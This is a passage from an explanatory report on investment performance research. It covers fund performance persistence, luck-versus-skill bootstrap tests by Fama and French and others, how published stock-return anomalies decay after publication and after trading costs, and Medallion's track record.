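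European funds have recently repeated their success more often than chance would predict, too. Edwards, Di Gioia and Smith report in *Europe Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* that 16% of stock funds in the top half in 2021 stayed there every year through 2025, against 6% expected by chance. They suggest that a strong run for momentum stocks helped the managers who already held them. According to Morningstar's *Past Performance Is Still Not a Promise*, 35 of the 1,212 European active funds in the top fifth of their categories in 2022 stayed there for three more years, which is 2.9%, against 0.8% expected by chance. Morningstar also found a correlation above 60% between the repeat rate for stock funds and the return on momentum.

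In Morningstar's US data, the one-year repeat rate for the top quartile often exceeded 30% in the calm markets of 2016 to 2019 and fell to around 15% when markets became turbulent in 2020. This fits the same explanation, because trends last longer in calm markets. The funds that repeated may have been skilled, but the test cannot distinguish skill from a lucky or persistent tilt.

### Comparing two five-year periods

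Some of the noise should average out over longer periods, and S&P also compares funds' rankings over 2016–2020 with their rankings over 2021–2025. Of the 318 large-cap funds in the top half in the first period, 39.6% were in the top half again in the second. Ganti and colleagues conclude that this is well below the 50% they would expect by chance.

That comparison is unfair to the funds because the 318 include 10.4% that closed or merged and 15.1% that changed style, none of which could appear in the later ranking. Of those still ranked, 39.6 / (39.6 + 34.9) = 53% finished in the top half. For funds that had been in the bottom half, the figure is 24.8 / (24.8 + 34.3) = 42%. Past winners therefore did somewhat better than past losers, which is consistent with a little persistence. The table repeats this calculation for other groups.

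| Share of still-ranked funds that finished in the top half | Former top-half funds | Former bottom-half funds |
|---|---|---|
| Large-cap, 2016–2020 to 2021–2025 | 53% | 42% |
| Mid-cap, same periods | 11% | 83% |
| Small-cap, same periods | 20% | 82% |
| All domestic funds, same periods | 47% | 54% |
| Large-cap, 2020–2022 to 2023–2025 | 36% | 68% |

The ranking of small-cap funds almost reversed. Of the 113 funds in the top quartile, 66 were in the bottom quartile five years later and 3 were still in the top. None of the 113 that started in the bottom quartile was still there. Skill can't produce this reversal, and bad luck in picking individual companies wouldn't produce it so uniformly. S&P ranks small-cap growth and value funds together, so the most likely cause is that one style led in the first period and the other in the second.

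Even the modest persistence among large-cap funds depends on the dates chosen. In the last row, which covers two three-year periods, past losers were almost twice as likely as past winners to finish in the top half.

Dimensional's *The Fund Landscape 2026* (2026) ranks US funds within their own Morningstar category, so growth funds are compared with growth funds. It averages results over eleven pairs of five-year periods, which reduces the influence of any one reversal. On average, 23% of stock funds in the top quartile in the first period were there again in the second, which is close to chance after allowing for fund closures. The share was 14% in the latest pair and between 20% and 27% in the other ten. Dimensional sells funds built on the idea that investors should trust market prices, so the finding suits its business.

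Bond funds did better, averaging 34%. In the S&P data, 18 of the 38 high-yield bond funds in the top quartile repeated over five years. But a bond fund can keep its lead by continuing to take more risk. In Morningstar's European study, funds with the highest-yielding bonds were about 15 percentage points more likely to stay in the top fifth than funds with the lowest-yielding ones. The extra yield compensates investors for default and other risks, so a fund that takes those risks will place higher in an ordinary ranking until the losses arrive.

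### Losing funds

The worst tenth of funds in Carhart's study charged an average of 1.92% a year, against 1.22% in the second-worst tenth, but this difference in charges explains less than a third of the difference in their alphas. Trading costs could explain all of the worst tenth's poor results only if they were about 3.5% for each purchase and sale, far above Carhart's estimates. Investors could avoid these funds but could not easily profit from the pattern, because the funds were small and investors could rarely sell them short.

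Choi and Zhao's figures suggest that poor performance has persisted less since 1993. The bottom tenth of funds still had a significantly negative market-adjusted alpha, but their four-factor alpha of −0.16% a month was no longer statistically significant.

Morningstar's *Should You Buy Last Year's Best-Performing Fund?* finds that bad results still predict future performance better than good results do. In its European data, 34.9% of funds in the bottom fifth of their category were there again a year later or had closed, while 17.8% reached the top fifth. Powell reports that 50.3% of bottom-quartile active funds in the US were still in the bottom quartile or had closed after five years.

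Ganti and colleagues also write that performance persisted at the bottom, but their evidence is that losing funds closed more often. Of all US stock funds in the bottom quartile in 2016–2020, 23% closed or merged in the next five years, compared with 10% of those in the top quartile. The returns of the surviving losers do not support the claim. Only 5% of the bottom-quartile funds were in the bottom quartile again, while 31% of the top-quartile funds had fallen into it. Including closures and mergers, 29% of the former losers and 41% of the former winners were in the bottom quartile or had disappeared. The reversal between styles probably outweighed any persistence in this period, whereas Morningstar compares funds within narrower categories and averages over many years.

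Fees are the most plausible reason that weak funds stay weak, since a fund charges them whether or not its manager is lucky. Among European stock funds that ranked in the bottom fifth for performance, 41.4% of those in the most expensive fifth were still at the bottom or had closed a year later, compared with 29.2% of those in the cheapest fifth. Low fees also helped winners, with 25.9% of the cheapest funds staying in the top fifth for performance, compared with 18.1% of the most expensive.

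## How much of a good record is skill rather than luck?

Because persistence tests can miss skilled managers, some researchers study the full records of all funds together. Chance alone will give some funds large alphas, but if more funds have them than chance can explain, some managers must be skilled.

The luckiest fund in a large group can look very good. Harvey and Liu (2022) simulated five years of returns for 186 funds with no true alpha (*Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns: Reexamining the Evidence*). On average, the best fund had a t-statistic of about 2.8, well above the usual threshold of 2.

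### Building a world without skill

To find out how much luck to expect, Fama and French used a bootstrap, a method that reshuffles real data to create artificial histories. Their sample was 3,156 active US stock funds from January 1984 to September 2006, which is 273 months. Fund companies often run new funds privately and open only the successful ones to the public, so Fama and French counted a fund's returns only after it had reached $5 million in assets. The test has five steps:

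1. Run the factor regression for each fund and record its alpha and t-statistic.
2. Subtract the fund's alpha from each of its monthly returns. A fund with an alpha of 0.2% a month loses 0.2 points every month. The adjusted returns keep the fund's volatility and factor exposures, but its true alpha is now zero.
3. Draw 273 months at random, with repeats allowed, and use the same months for every fund.
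4. Run the regressions again on these months. Any alpha that appears is luck.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 10,000 artificial histories. Sort the t-statistics in each one and compare them with the real t-statistics at the same rank.

The test uses t-statistics instead of alphas because funds with short or volatile records are more likely to have large alphas. It uses the same months for every fund because many funds hold similar stocks and therefore tend to be lucky at the same time.

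Cochrane explains the logic with two imaginary managers, one who always earns 5% and one who always loses 5%. Subtracting each manager's average leaves no variation to reshuffle, so every simulated alpha is zero. The real alphas of 5% and −5% therefore can't be luck. The same reasoning works for a large group of ordinary funds, but it shows only that some of them have skill, not which ones.

These are the t-statistics from the three-factor model at several ranks. The fund at the 95th percentile did better than 95% of the others.

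| Percentile | Simulated, no alpha | Real, after expenses | Real, before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 50th | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

Fama and French simulated a market in which no fund has alpha after expenses, meaning every manager is just good enough to cover all costs. Real funds did worse than the simulated ones at almost every rank, and only the top 3% or so matched them. When Fama and French added momentum to the model, even those funds fell slightly short.

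About 30% of the funds had a positive measured net alpha, but most of them were probably lucky. Funds near the 90th percentile beat their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year, but the 90th percentile was even higher in about 90% of the simulated histories. Some managers may well have earned more than their costs, but they are ranked among bad funds that got lucky. Fama and French estimate that the top 3% of funds, taken together, had a true net alpha of about zero, which is also what they expect from low-cost index funds.

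Before expenses, the real t-statistics were more spread out than the simulated ones at both the high and low ends. Some managers therefore picked stocks well enough to more than cover their trading costs, and others picked badly.

### How large the true alphas are

To measure this spread, Fama and French added skill back into the simulation by giving each fund a true gross alpha drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. They tried different standard deviations until the simulated t-statistics resembled the real ones. A standard deviation of 1.25% a year fit best, giving an average 95th percentile t-statistic of 2.02, against 2.04 for the real funds. Under this distribution, about 16% of funds have a true gross alpha above 1.25% a year and about 2.3% have one above 2.5%. Just as many have equally large negative alphas.

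Standard deviations of true gross alpha below 0.75% or above 1.75% fit the data poorly. Skill also looked rarer among bigger funds. For funds that had passed $250 million in assets, a standard deviation of 0.75% fit the top performers better, which would put only about 5% of those funds above a gross alpha of 1.25%.

Luck varies much more than skill. The average standard error of a fund's alpha was 3.4% a year, nearly three times the 1.25% spread in true alpha. Because variances add, skill accounts for about 1.25² / (1.25² + 3.4²) = 12% of the variation in measured alphas. On these assumptions, a fund with a measured gross alpha of 5% and a typical standard error has an expected true alpha of about 0.6%. Skill's share is much larger over a long record. With 20 years of data and a tracking error of 6%, the standard error is 1.3%, skill's share is 46%, and the same 5% would imply a true alpha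 of about 2.3%.

### Why an earlier bootstrap found more skill

Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2006), in *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?*, had run a similar test on funds from 1975 to 2002 and concluded that a "sizable minority" of managers really do pick stocks well. After expenses and with four factors, the real 95th percentile beat the simulated one in more than 99% of their simulations. Fama and French changed the test one feature at a time to find out why their own result was so different:

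| Version of the test | Simulations in which the real 95th percentile was higher |
|---|---|
| Kosowski and colleagues' original | over 99% |
| Same funds, but the same random months for every fund | 82% |
| Also includes funds with short records, once they reach $5 million | 68% |
| Also moves the period to 1984–2006 | 24% |

Kosowski and colleagues reshuffled each fund's returns separately, which removes some of the luck that funds share and makes the real results look more exceptional than they are. They also required 60 months of returns, which adds survivorship bias.

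But the biggest drop comes from the change of period. Fama and French suggest that the 1970s may have had fewer funds and a larger share of skilled managers, and that the best later left for better-paid work such as running hedge funds. Errors in the early data may also have inflated the results. Either way, an estimate from 1975 to 2002 is a poor guide to skill today.

### Counting the lucky funds

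Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, set out to estimate the share of funds with positive net alpha, which neither bootstrap estimates directly. They started from each fund's p-value, the probability of measuring an alpha at least as far from zero as the fund's if its true alpha were zero.

The p-values of funds with zero alpha are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half of them are above 0.5. If funds with a true alpha have p-values close to 0, almost all the p-values above 0.5 belong to zero-alpha funds. Suppose 375 of 1,000 funds have a p-value above 0.5. Doubling that gives about 750 funds with zero alpha. About 38 of those (5%) will have a t-statistic above 1.65 by luck, and these are called "false discoveries". If 56 funds in total have a t-statistic above 1.65, about 18 of them are skilled.

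For 2,076 US stock funds from 1975 to 2006, Barras and colleagues estimated that 75.4% had zero alpha after expenses, 24.0% had negative alpha and 0.6% had positive alpha. The 0.6% was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Before expenses, they estimated that 9.6% had positive alpha over the same period. Using only data through early 1990, they estimated that 14.4% had positive alpha after expenses. When they split the records into five-year pieces, to catch managers who were good only for a while, the estimate was 2.4%.

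They also used the method to choose funds. Each January from 1980 to 2006, they bought the funds with the best records, choosing more strictly when they estimated that many funds had been lucky. This portfolio had a four-factor alpha of 1.45% a year after expenses. It did better than Carhart's winners, although some of the test covers years when skilled managers seem to have been more common.

### The trouble with weak tests

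The method assumes that funds with a nonzero true alpha have p-values near zero, but many don't. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, simulated funds with realistic records and found that the method wrongly puts about 65% of funds with a true alpha of ±2% a year in the zero-alpha group. For funds with a true alpha of ±1%, the share is 90%.

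A short calculation gives the same 65%. The average fund in the data had 180 months of returns, so the standard error of its alpha is about 2% a year. If its true alpha is 2%, its t-statistic will average 1. Its p-value exceeds 0.5 whenever the t-statistic falls between −0.67 and 0.67, which happens about 32% of the time. The method doubles that share and so estimates that about 65% of funds with a true alpha of 2% have zero alpha.

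The results before and after expenses also contradict each other. Expenses average about 1% a year, so if 75% of funds had zero alpha after expenses, at least 75% should have had positive alpha before them. The method found only 9.6%.

In one simulation by Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, 6% of funds had an alpha of zero, 86% had −1% and 7.5% had 1%. The method they were testing classified about 80% of the funds as having zero alpha, 20% as negative and almost none as positive, which is close to the published result for real funds. Adding more funds does not help, because each fund's own record is still too noisy. In a similar simulation, even 200 years of monthly returns per fund were not enough for accurate estimates.

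Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2020), in *Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance*, replied that the error shrinks with more data. With returns up to 2018, the method misclassified 32% of funds with a true alpha of 2%. That is a large improvement, but the method still misses enough skilled funds that the 0.6% estimate is probably too low. Ferson and Chen (2020), in *How Many Good and Bad Funds are There, Really?*, changed the method to allow for weak tests and estimated the size and typical alpha of each group of funds.

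### Testing the two bootstraps

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects skill when skill exists. Harvey and Liu measured it for both bootstraps by running them on artificial data in which they knew which funds had skill. They started with real fund returns and set every alpha to zero. In some versions they then gave a random 5% of the funds a true information ratio of 0.75, which is very good.

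When no fund had any alpha, a test at the 5% level should have wrongly indicated skill 5% of the time. The method of Kosowski and colleagues did so in 8.5% to 23.2% of cases, depending on the percentile examined. The rate was too high because the method does not draw the factor returns and the rest of each fund's return from the same months.

Fama and French's method had the opposite problem. When 5% of the funds were skilled, it detected skill at most 15% of the time, even with a more lenient 10% threshold. The cause is how the method treats young funds. A fund with 23 months of returns may appear in a simulated history with only 11 of them, and a regression on so few months can produce a huge t-statistic. Fama and French expected funds with too many months to balance those with too few, but extra months hardly change the range of t-statistics, while missing months widen it a lot. The best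 simulated funds therefore look too good, and real funds seldom beat them.

Harvey and Liu recommend drawing the same months for all funds, as Fama and French do, but including only funds with at least 60 months of returns. This brings the false alarm rate close to the intended level. They also offer a version that leaves out fewer short-lived funds, because it requires only 12 months of returns and drops implausible t-statistics from the simulations.

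Even the corrected test has little power. With a 60-month minimum, it detected the skilled 5% at most about 22% of the time over five years. The best t-statistic averaged 2.94 among the skilled funds, barely above the 2.65 among the unskilled funds. The highest measured alpha was larger, on average, among the unskilled funds, which outnumbered the skilled ones 19 to 1.

Applied to real funds, the corrected tests give evidence of skill "somewhere between" that of the two earlier papers. Harvey and Liu test whether any fund beats its benchmark after fees, not how many do, so their paper doesn't give a base rate. But their criticism suggests that the 1.25% spread may be somewhat low. If the simulated t-statistics are too spread out before any skill is added, Fama and French would have matched the real ones by adding too little skill.

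### Newer estimates

Recent studies don't settle what share of funds are skilled, partly because they measure other things. DeMiguel, Martín-Utrera and Uppal (2026) report in *Rethinking Mutual Fund Performance* that 47% to 61% of US funds had positive measured alpha before fees, depending on the benchmark. These counts are weak evidence of skill, since about half of all funds would have positive measured alpha even if none had any true alpha.

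DeMiguel and colleagues' main concern is that ordinary alpha assumes investors can bet against a factor by selling it short. If a fund returned −2% while its benchmark factor returned −3%, its alpha is 1%, but investors who can't short the factor lose 2%. When they count only alpha that such investors could earn, the share of funds with positive alpha falls to between 10% and 35% on six of their seven benchmarks. This measure is better evidence of what investors can earn than of which managers are skilled, because a factor's bad years can lower a manager's measured alpha.

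In *Skill and Efficiency in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry*, Oh and Patton (2026) use returns from 1999 to 2023 to split managers' alpha into two parts. One is the ability to collect the reward for a factor, and they call the rest skill. Managers differ significantly in both, but skill is less persistent.

Other researchers try to pick good funds instead of estimating how many there are. *Optimal Radial Weighting for Robust Mutual Fund Selection* (2026) offers a method for limiting the expected share of chosen funds that have no true positive alpha. *Inference on effect size after multiple hypothesis testing* (2025) identifies five US bond funds with significantly positive alpha, but notes that a significant alpha may still be too small to matter. Weak tests miss many good funds, so the number that pass is a minimum estimate of how many exist.

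### A range of base rates

The answer depends on how much alpha counts as skill. Fama and French's distribution describes alpha before expenses, but their figures also show that expenses took about 1.3 points a year from the average fund. Subtracting that amount from every fund gives the share with a given net alpha:

| True net alpha | Spread of 0.75% | Spread of 1.25% (best fit) | Spread of 1.75% |
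|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 4% | 15% | 23% |
| Above 1% a year | 0.1% | 3% | 9% |
| Above 2% a year | below 0.1% | 0.4% | 3% |

Real funds charge different fees, so the odds should be better than these for cheap funds and worse for expensive ones. The normal distribution may also be a poor fit at the extremes, and a few exceptional managers could exist without changing the overall pattern much.

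Cochrane's notes allow a second estimate. In Fama and French's four-factor results after expenses, funds' t-statistics had a mean of −0.53 and a standard deviation of 1.32, compared with a standard deviation of 1.18 in the simulation. The difference in spread implies that "true" t-statistics have a standard deviation of about 0.60, which would mean that 19% of funds have a true t-statistic above zero. This is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that good and bad funds contribute equally to the extra spread, when bad funds contribute more.

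Barras and colleagues' estimates of the share of skilled funds, 0.6% and 2.4%, are at the low end and are probably too low, because weak tests miss skilled funds. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou based their simulations on estimates that 7.5% to 13% of funds have a positive alpha, typically about 1% a year.

A defensible base rate for any positive net alpha is therefore about 1% to 20% of funds. For a net alpha of at least 1% a year, the range is almost none to about 13%, and the best-fitting spread gives 3%. Most of the data behind these figures end in 2006, and evidence that skill was more common in earlier decades favours the lower half of each range. Sellers of trading programs would hardly consider a net alpha of 2% a year impressive, but perhaps one fund in 250 had it, and at most about one in 30.

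## Do published trading strategies keep working after they are published?

Published trading strategies are easier to judge than funds, which have short records and managers whose stock-picking methods outsiders seldom know. Anyone can rebuild a published strategy from decades of stock data and compare its returns before and after the paper came out. Economists call such a strategy an anomaly if standard risk models do not explain its return. Leading finance journals published more than 200 anomalies between 1973 and 2016, according to *What Useful Alphas?* (Chen and Welch, 2026). They are a natural comparison group for any new trading signal, including one that an AI system finds.

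### How researchers test an anomaly

Most of the tests follow the same steps:

1. Each month, rank all stocks by some characteristic, such as their return over the past year.
2. Divide the ranking into five or ten equal groups.
3. Buy the group that should do best and sell short the group that should do worst. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, so the seller gains if the price falls.
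4. Record the difference between the two groups' returns, and repeat for every month in the data.
5. Check whether the average difference has a high t-statistic, and whether any alpha remains after a regression on the market or other factors.

If the past year's winners return 1.5% in a month and its losers return 0.9%, a trader who buys $100 of winners and sells short $100 of losers gains $1.50 on the first position and loses $0.90 on the second, keeping $0.60. Researchers would record this as a return of 0.6%, or 60 basis points (bp). Moves in the whole market mostly cancel out between the two positions.

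The researcher must also decide how much of each stock to hold. An equal-weighted portfolio puts the same amount of money into every stock, while a value-weighted one puts more into bigger companies. The choice matters a great deal because thousands of listed companies are tiny.

### The fall after the sample and the fall after publication

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) tested 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 peer-reviewed studies. For each predictor, they bought the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and sold the fifth with the lowest. The average t-statistic over the original studies' sample periods was 3.55, higher than the t-statistics of 99% of the funds in Fama and French's data. However, journals rarely publish predictors with weak results, which raises this average.

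McLean and Pontiff split each predictor's history at two dates, the end of the original sample and the month of publication:

| Period | Average length | Average return per month | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 323 months | 58.2 bp | |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 40.2 bp | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 26.4 bp | 58% |

The estimated falls come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier return. Calculating them from the averages in the table gives slightly different falls of 31% and 55%.

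Comparing returns after the sample ends with returns after publication helps to separate luck from competition. If a researcher searched through many patterns and published a fluke, its return should drop as soon as the sample ends, whether or not anyone reads the paper. If the pattern was a real pricing error and traders learned of it from the journal, the return should hold up until publication and then drop. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% drop before publication as an upper limit on the effect of statistical bias, since some traders probably saw early drafts. The other 32 points are then a lower limit on the effect of publication.

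Cheaper trading would have shrunk anomaly returns over time even if nobody had published anything. To allow for this, McLean and Pontiff also compared predictors with one another in the same month. The fall after publication was then 53%, almost as large as without this adjustment. But the part of it that came on top of the fall already seen between the sample's end and publication shrank from 18.7 to 13.1 bp, or about 23% of the original return.

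Other evidence suggests that traders responded to the papers. After publication, trading volume rose in the stocks involved, and short sellers bet more heavily against the stocks the papers had identified as losers. Returns held up better for stocks that were risky or expensive to trade.

But *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) casts doubt on how much publication itself reduces returns. It matches 200 published predictors with patterns from a computer search that used no economic theory. After the original samples ended, the published predictors kept 53% of their return and the computer's patterns kept 51%. This similarity suggests that much of the decline probably has little to do with people reading journals. The evidence isn't decisive, because the search found the same themes as the academic research, so traders acting on related papers may also have reduced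 the returns of the computer's patterns.

Either way, a buyer should expect about half of a published return to disappear, and perhaps more for recent discoveries. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* reports that the loss in Sharpe ratio was 5 percentage points larger for each later year of publication. This trend fits both explanations, because over time researchers searched the same data more often and traders copied ideas faster.

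### Do the original findings hold up?

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, argue that a t-statistic of 2 is too low a bar when researchers have tested hundreds of factors, and they ask for more than 3. About 23 in 1,000 worthless signals would pass a bar of 2 by luck, compared with about one in 1,000 at a bar of 3. They conclude that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false".

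A draft of *Replicating Anomalies* (Hou, Xue and Zhang, 2017) reports that 80 to 158 of 296 published findings (27% to 53%) were false, depending on the method of correction for multiple testing. The claim that most findings are false therefore holds only at the top of that range. The true share may be higher, because researchers rarely report the tests that failed.

The same draft shows how a literature could fill up with false results. Suppose researchers test 300 patterns, of which 100 are real. Their tests detect a real pattern 40% of the time and wrongly accept a false one 5% of the time. They would find 40 real patterns and 10 false ones, so 80% of their findings would be true. If they also reworked half of their failures, changing the sample or the method until the results looked significant, they would publish 70 real patterns and 105 false ones, and only 40% would be true. This share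 depends heavily on the amount of reworking, which Hou and colleagues had to guess.

Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) rebuilt 452 anomalies and found that 65% did not reach a t-statistic of 1.96. At a threshold of 2.78, which allows for multiple testing, 82% failed. Among anomalies related to liquidity and other trading frictions, 96% did not reach 1.96.

Their main change was to reduce the influence of microcaps, companies whose market value would put them in the smallest fifth of the New York Stock Exchange. Microcaps make up about 60% of US stocks but only 3% of market value. Suppose a strategy earns 1.5% a month in microcaps and 0.2% in other stocks, and its long and short sides each hold the same mix of the two as the market. An equal-weighted test would give a return of 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.98% a month, while a value-weighted test would give 0.03 × 1.5 + 0.97 × 0.2 = 0.24%. Few investors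 could earn the 0.98%, because microcaps are expensive to trade and a large order would move their prices.

Weighting explains only part of the failures. According to Chen and Zimmermann's *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing* (2021), when Hou and colleagues used the original sample periods, equal weights and cutoffs based on all stocks, the failure rate fell from 65% to 43%. Chen and Zimmermann attribute most of the remaining failures to the list of anomalies. Its 452 anomalies include only 240 distinct characteristics, and the rest are the same strategies with different holding periods. Only 118 of the 240 had clearly significant returns in the original papers. Chen and Zimmermann reproduced 117 of those with a t-statistic above 1.96, and the last one reached 1.93. In their own wider list, 158 of 161 clear predictors met the 1.96 threshold.

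Their 98% success rate shows that the original researchers calculated correctly, but not that the patterns were real, because a fluke will also reappear when someone repeats the same method on the same data.

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, went further, building 153 factors in 93 countries. Kelly and Pedersen also work for AQR Capital Management, an investment firm, so they have an interest in the outcome. They trace how the success rate changes with each choice:

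| Step | Factors that replicate |
|---|---|
| Result of Hou and colleagues | 35% |
| Use a longer sample, 15 more factors and different portfolio rules | 55.6% |
| Drop factors that the original studies did not find significant | 61.3% |
| Test alpha against the market instead of raw return | 82.4% |
| Apply a standard correction for testing many factors | 75.6% |
| Use a Bayesian model instead of that correction | 82.4% |

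Jensen and colleagues' portfolio rules did not rely on microcaps, since they gave tiny stocks very little weight. The rules also capped the weight of giant companies and compared the top and bottom thirds of stocks instead of tenths. Together, these portfolio changes raised the rate by about 21 points, and the switch to alpha raised it by about another 21.

The switch from raw return to alpha is reasonable. A strategy that buys low-beta stocks and sells short high-beta ones has a negative beta, say −0.5. If the market earns 0.6% a month above the risk-free rate, the strategy should lose 0.3%. If it breaks even instead, it looks like a failure by raw return but has an alpha of 0.3%, which an investor could earn by also holding an index fund.

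But the result depends on which factors the regression includes. The 2017 draft by Hou and colleagues tested its 161 successful anomalies against a model with size, investment and profitability factors as well as the market, and only 46 kept a significant alpha. Many anomalies seem to be versions of one another. Jensen and colleagues agree, and sort their 153 factors into 13 themes. Their Bayesian model starts by assuming that every alpha is zero, which lowers the estimates, but it also counts evidence for one factor toward similar ones.

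The strongest evidence that the factors weren't just luck is that they also worked in other countries, where the original researchers hadn't looked. Results abroad also depend on the method. *Replicating and Digesting Anomalies in the Chinese A-share Market* finds no significant return for 83% of 469 anomalies, using value weights and a method similar to Hou and colleagues'.

Much of the dispute is therefore about definitions. Most published patterns appeared in the data, but many were weak among larger companies and many overlapped. A trader also needs to know how much of the return is left after costs.

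### Trading costs

A strategy's trading cost depends on how often it replaces its stocks and how expensive those stocks are to trade. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2015), in *A Taxonomy of Anomalies and their Trading Costs*, estimated costs for 23 well-known anomalies from 1963 or 1973 to 2012. These five show the range, with all returns and costs in percent per month:

| Anomaly | Stocks replaced per month | Gross return | Trading cost | Net return |
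|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (buy small companies) | 1% | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Value (buy cheap stocks) | 3% | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Momentum (buy the past year's winners) | 35% | 1.33 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Earnings drift (buy after surprisingly good earnings) | 35% | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Reversal (buy last month's losers) | 91% | 0.37 | 1.65 | −1.28 |

Momentum still had a significant return after trading costs, but earnings drift did not (t-statistic 1.60). Novy-Marx and Velikov found that traders could reduce these costs a lot by setting a stricter standard for buying a stock than for keeping it. With such measures, most of the strategies that replaced less than half their stocks each month earned significant net returns.

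These results probably overstate what a trader would earn today, because Novy-Marx and Velikov chose strong anomalies and most of their data predate 2005. Chen and Velikov (2023), in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, studied 204 anomalies separately before and after publication. They charged half of the bid-ask spread, the gap between buying and selling prices, for every purchase and sale. After publication, the average anomaly traded about 40% of one side's value each month, at an average spread of 85 bp. That implies a monthly cost of roughly 0.40 × 85 = 34 bp, close to the 30 bp they measured.

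| Average of 204 anomalies, bp per month | Gross | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, original sample | 68 | 74 | −7 |
| Original design, after publication | 28 | 30 | −1 |
| Cheaper design, original sample | 61 | 17 | 44 |
| Cheaper design, after publication | 16 | 7 | 9 |
| Cheaper design, after publication and after 2005 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

For each anomaly, Chen and Velikov compared up to 21 low-cost versions and chose the one with the best net return in the original sample as the cheaper design. They used no later data to choose it, so the last two rows are a fair test. Even the 4 bp leaves out the effect of large orders on prices and the fees for borrowing shares, which average 10 to 20 bp a month.

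Choosing the best anomalies doesn't help much. An anomaly at the 90th percentile netted 91 basis points (bp) a month in its original sample, but Chen and Velikov estimate that it would now net 6 to 10 bp. A portfolio combining many anomalies netted about 180 bp a month before 2006 and at most around 20 bp afterwards. Chen and Velikov don't rule out better strategies, and cite a more complex model that netted 210 bp a month from 1991 to 2014 when it could trade microcaps.

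### Anomaly returns since 2005

The most recent count, by Chen and Welch in July 2026, measures about 200 anomalies before costs. It separates the effect of time from the effect of company size:

| Median return, bp per month | All stocks | Without microcaps |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 48 | 26 |
| After 2005 | 19 | 7 |

"Without microcaps" means roughly the 3,000 largest companies, which make up 90% of the market's value. A median of 7 bp a month is less than 1% a year, and a third of the anomalies lost money. The figures after 2005 may be slightly too favorable, because some of the papers came out as late as 2016, so their original samples could include years after 2005.

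Chen and Welch used the spread of t-statistics across anomalies to estimate how much of the remaining return is luck. If every anomaly were worthless, the t-statistics would still have a variance of about 1. The actual variance was 1.09, so only about 1 − 1/1.09 = 8% of the variance reflects real differences between anomalies. They therefore cut every return by about 92%, which reduces the best one from 66 to 6 basis points a month.

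This correction is a little too strong because it pulls every return toward zero, although the typical anomaly earned 7 bp a month. Pulling returns toward 7 bp instead would leave the best anomaly with about 7 + 0.08 × 59 = 12 bp a month, or 1.4% a year before costs. Earning this would also require selling stocks short, which most mutual funds rarely do.

Strategies that buy profitable companies did better than the rest, averaging about 0.25% a month. Chen and Welch tested only the standard published versions, so their results don't cover strategies that use private data or combine signals with machine learning.

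### Momentum since 1993

Momentum shows how uneven the decline can be. Jegadeesh and Titman published the best-known study of momentum in 1993, reporting returns of 1.0% to 1.5% a month. In 2001, as McLean and Pontiff note, they found that the returns had risen since publication, so traders did not compete the profit away at once. Novy-Marx and Velikov found that a value-weighted version earned 1.33% a month before costs and 0.68% after them over the half-century to 2012. They also estimate that about $5 billion of new money on each of the long and short sides would have eliminated the profit.

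The return to momentum then weakened, as Choi and Zhao found for the years after 1993. Chen and Welch describe momentum strategies as "essentially dead" among larger companies after 2005. Two variants remain among their ten best anomalies, at about 0.5% a month before costs. Both rank stocks by their returns in selected calendar months of earlier years.

Academics still trust momentum and profitability more than other anomalies, according to a 2026 survey by Welch. But the two surviving variants are the best of many, so luck probably accounts for part of their 50 bp return. Momentum also occasionally crashes, which its average return doesn't show. Novy-Marx and Velikov estimated trading costs of 65 bp a month for ordinary momentum, which would exceed the whole return, although trading larger companies is cheaper now.

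## Which traders have kept an edge for many years?

Some traders have beaten the market for decades. The clearest case is Medallion, a fund that mathematician James Simons's firm, Renaissance Technologies, has run since 1988. The fund trades many kinds of assets by computer and usually holds its positions only briefly.

### Medallion's record

The finance professor Bradford Cornell presented Medallion's record in *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* (2020). According to a summary in *Renaissance*, a post on the investing blog The 7 Circles, the fund returned 63.3% a year before fees and 39.2% after fees from 1988 to 2018, while the market returned 10%. It had no losing year before fees. Its market beta and factor exposures were all negative, so its alpha was larger than its return above the risk-free rate.

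Fees explain the gap between the two figures. Institutional Investor (2025) reports a management fee of 4% of assets and a performance fee of 36% to 44% of profits. A fund that earned 70% and charged 4% of assets plus 40% of the remaining profit would return (70 − 4) × 0.6 = 39.6% to investors. Since 2005 the investors have been current and former insiders, so much of the fee income goes to them.

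Luck can't explain this record. The yearly returns before fees averaged 66% with a standard deviation of about 32%, so the standard error over 31 years is about 5.7 points. After subtracting the risk-free rate, the t-statistic is about 11. In Harvey and Liu's simulation of 186 funds without skill, the highest t-statistic averaged 2.8.

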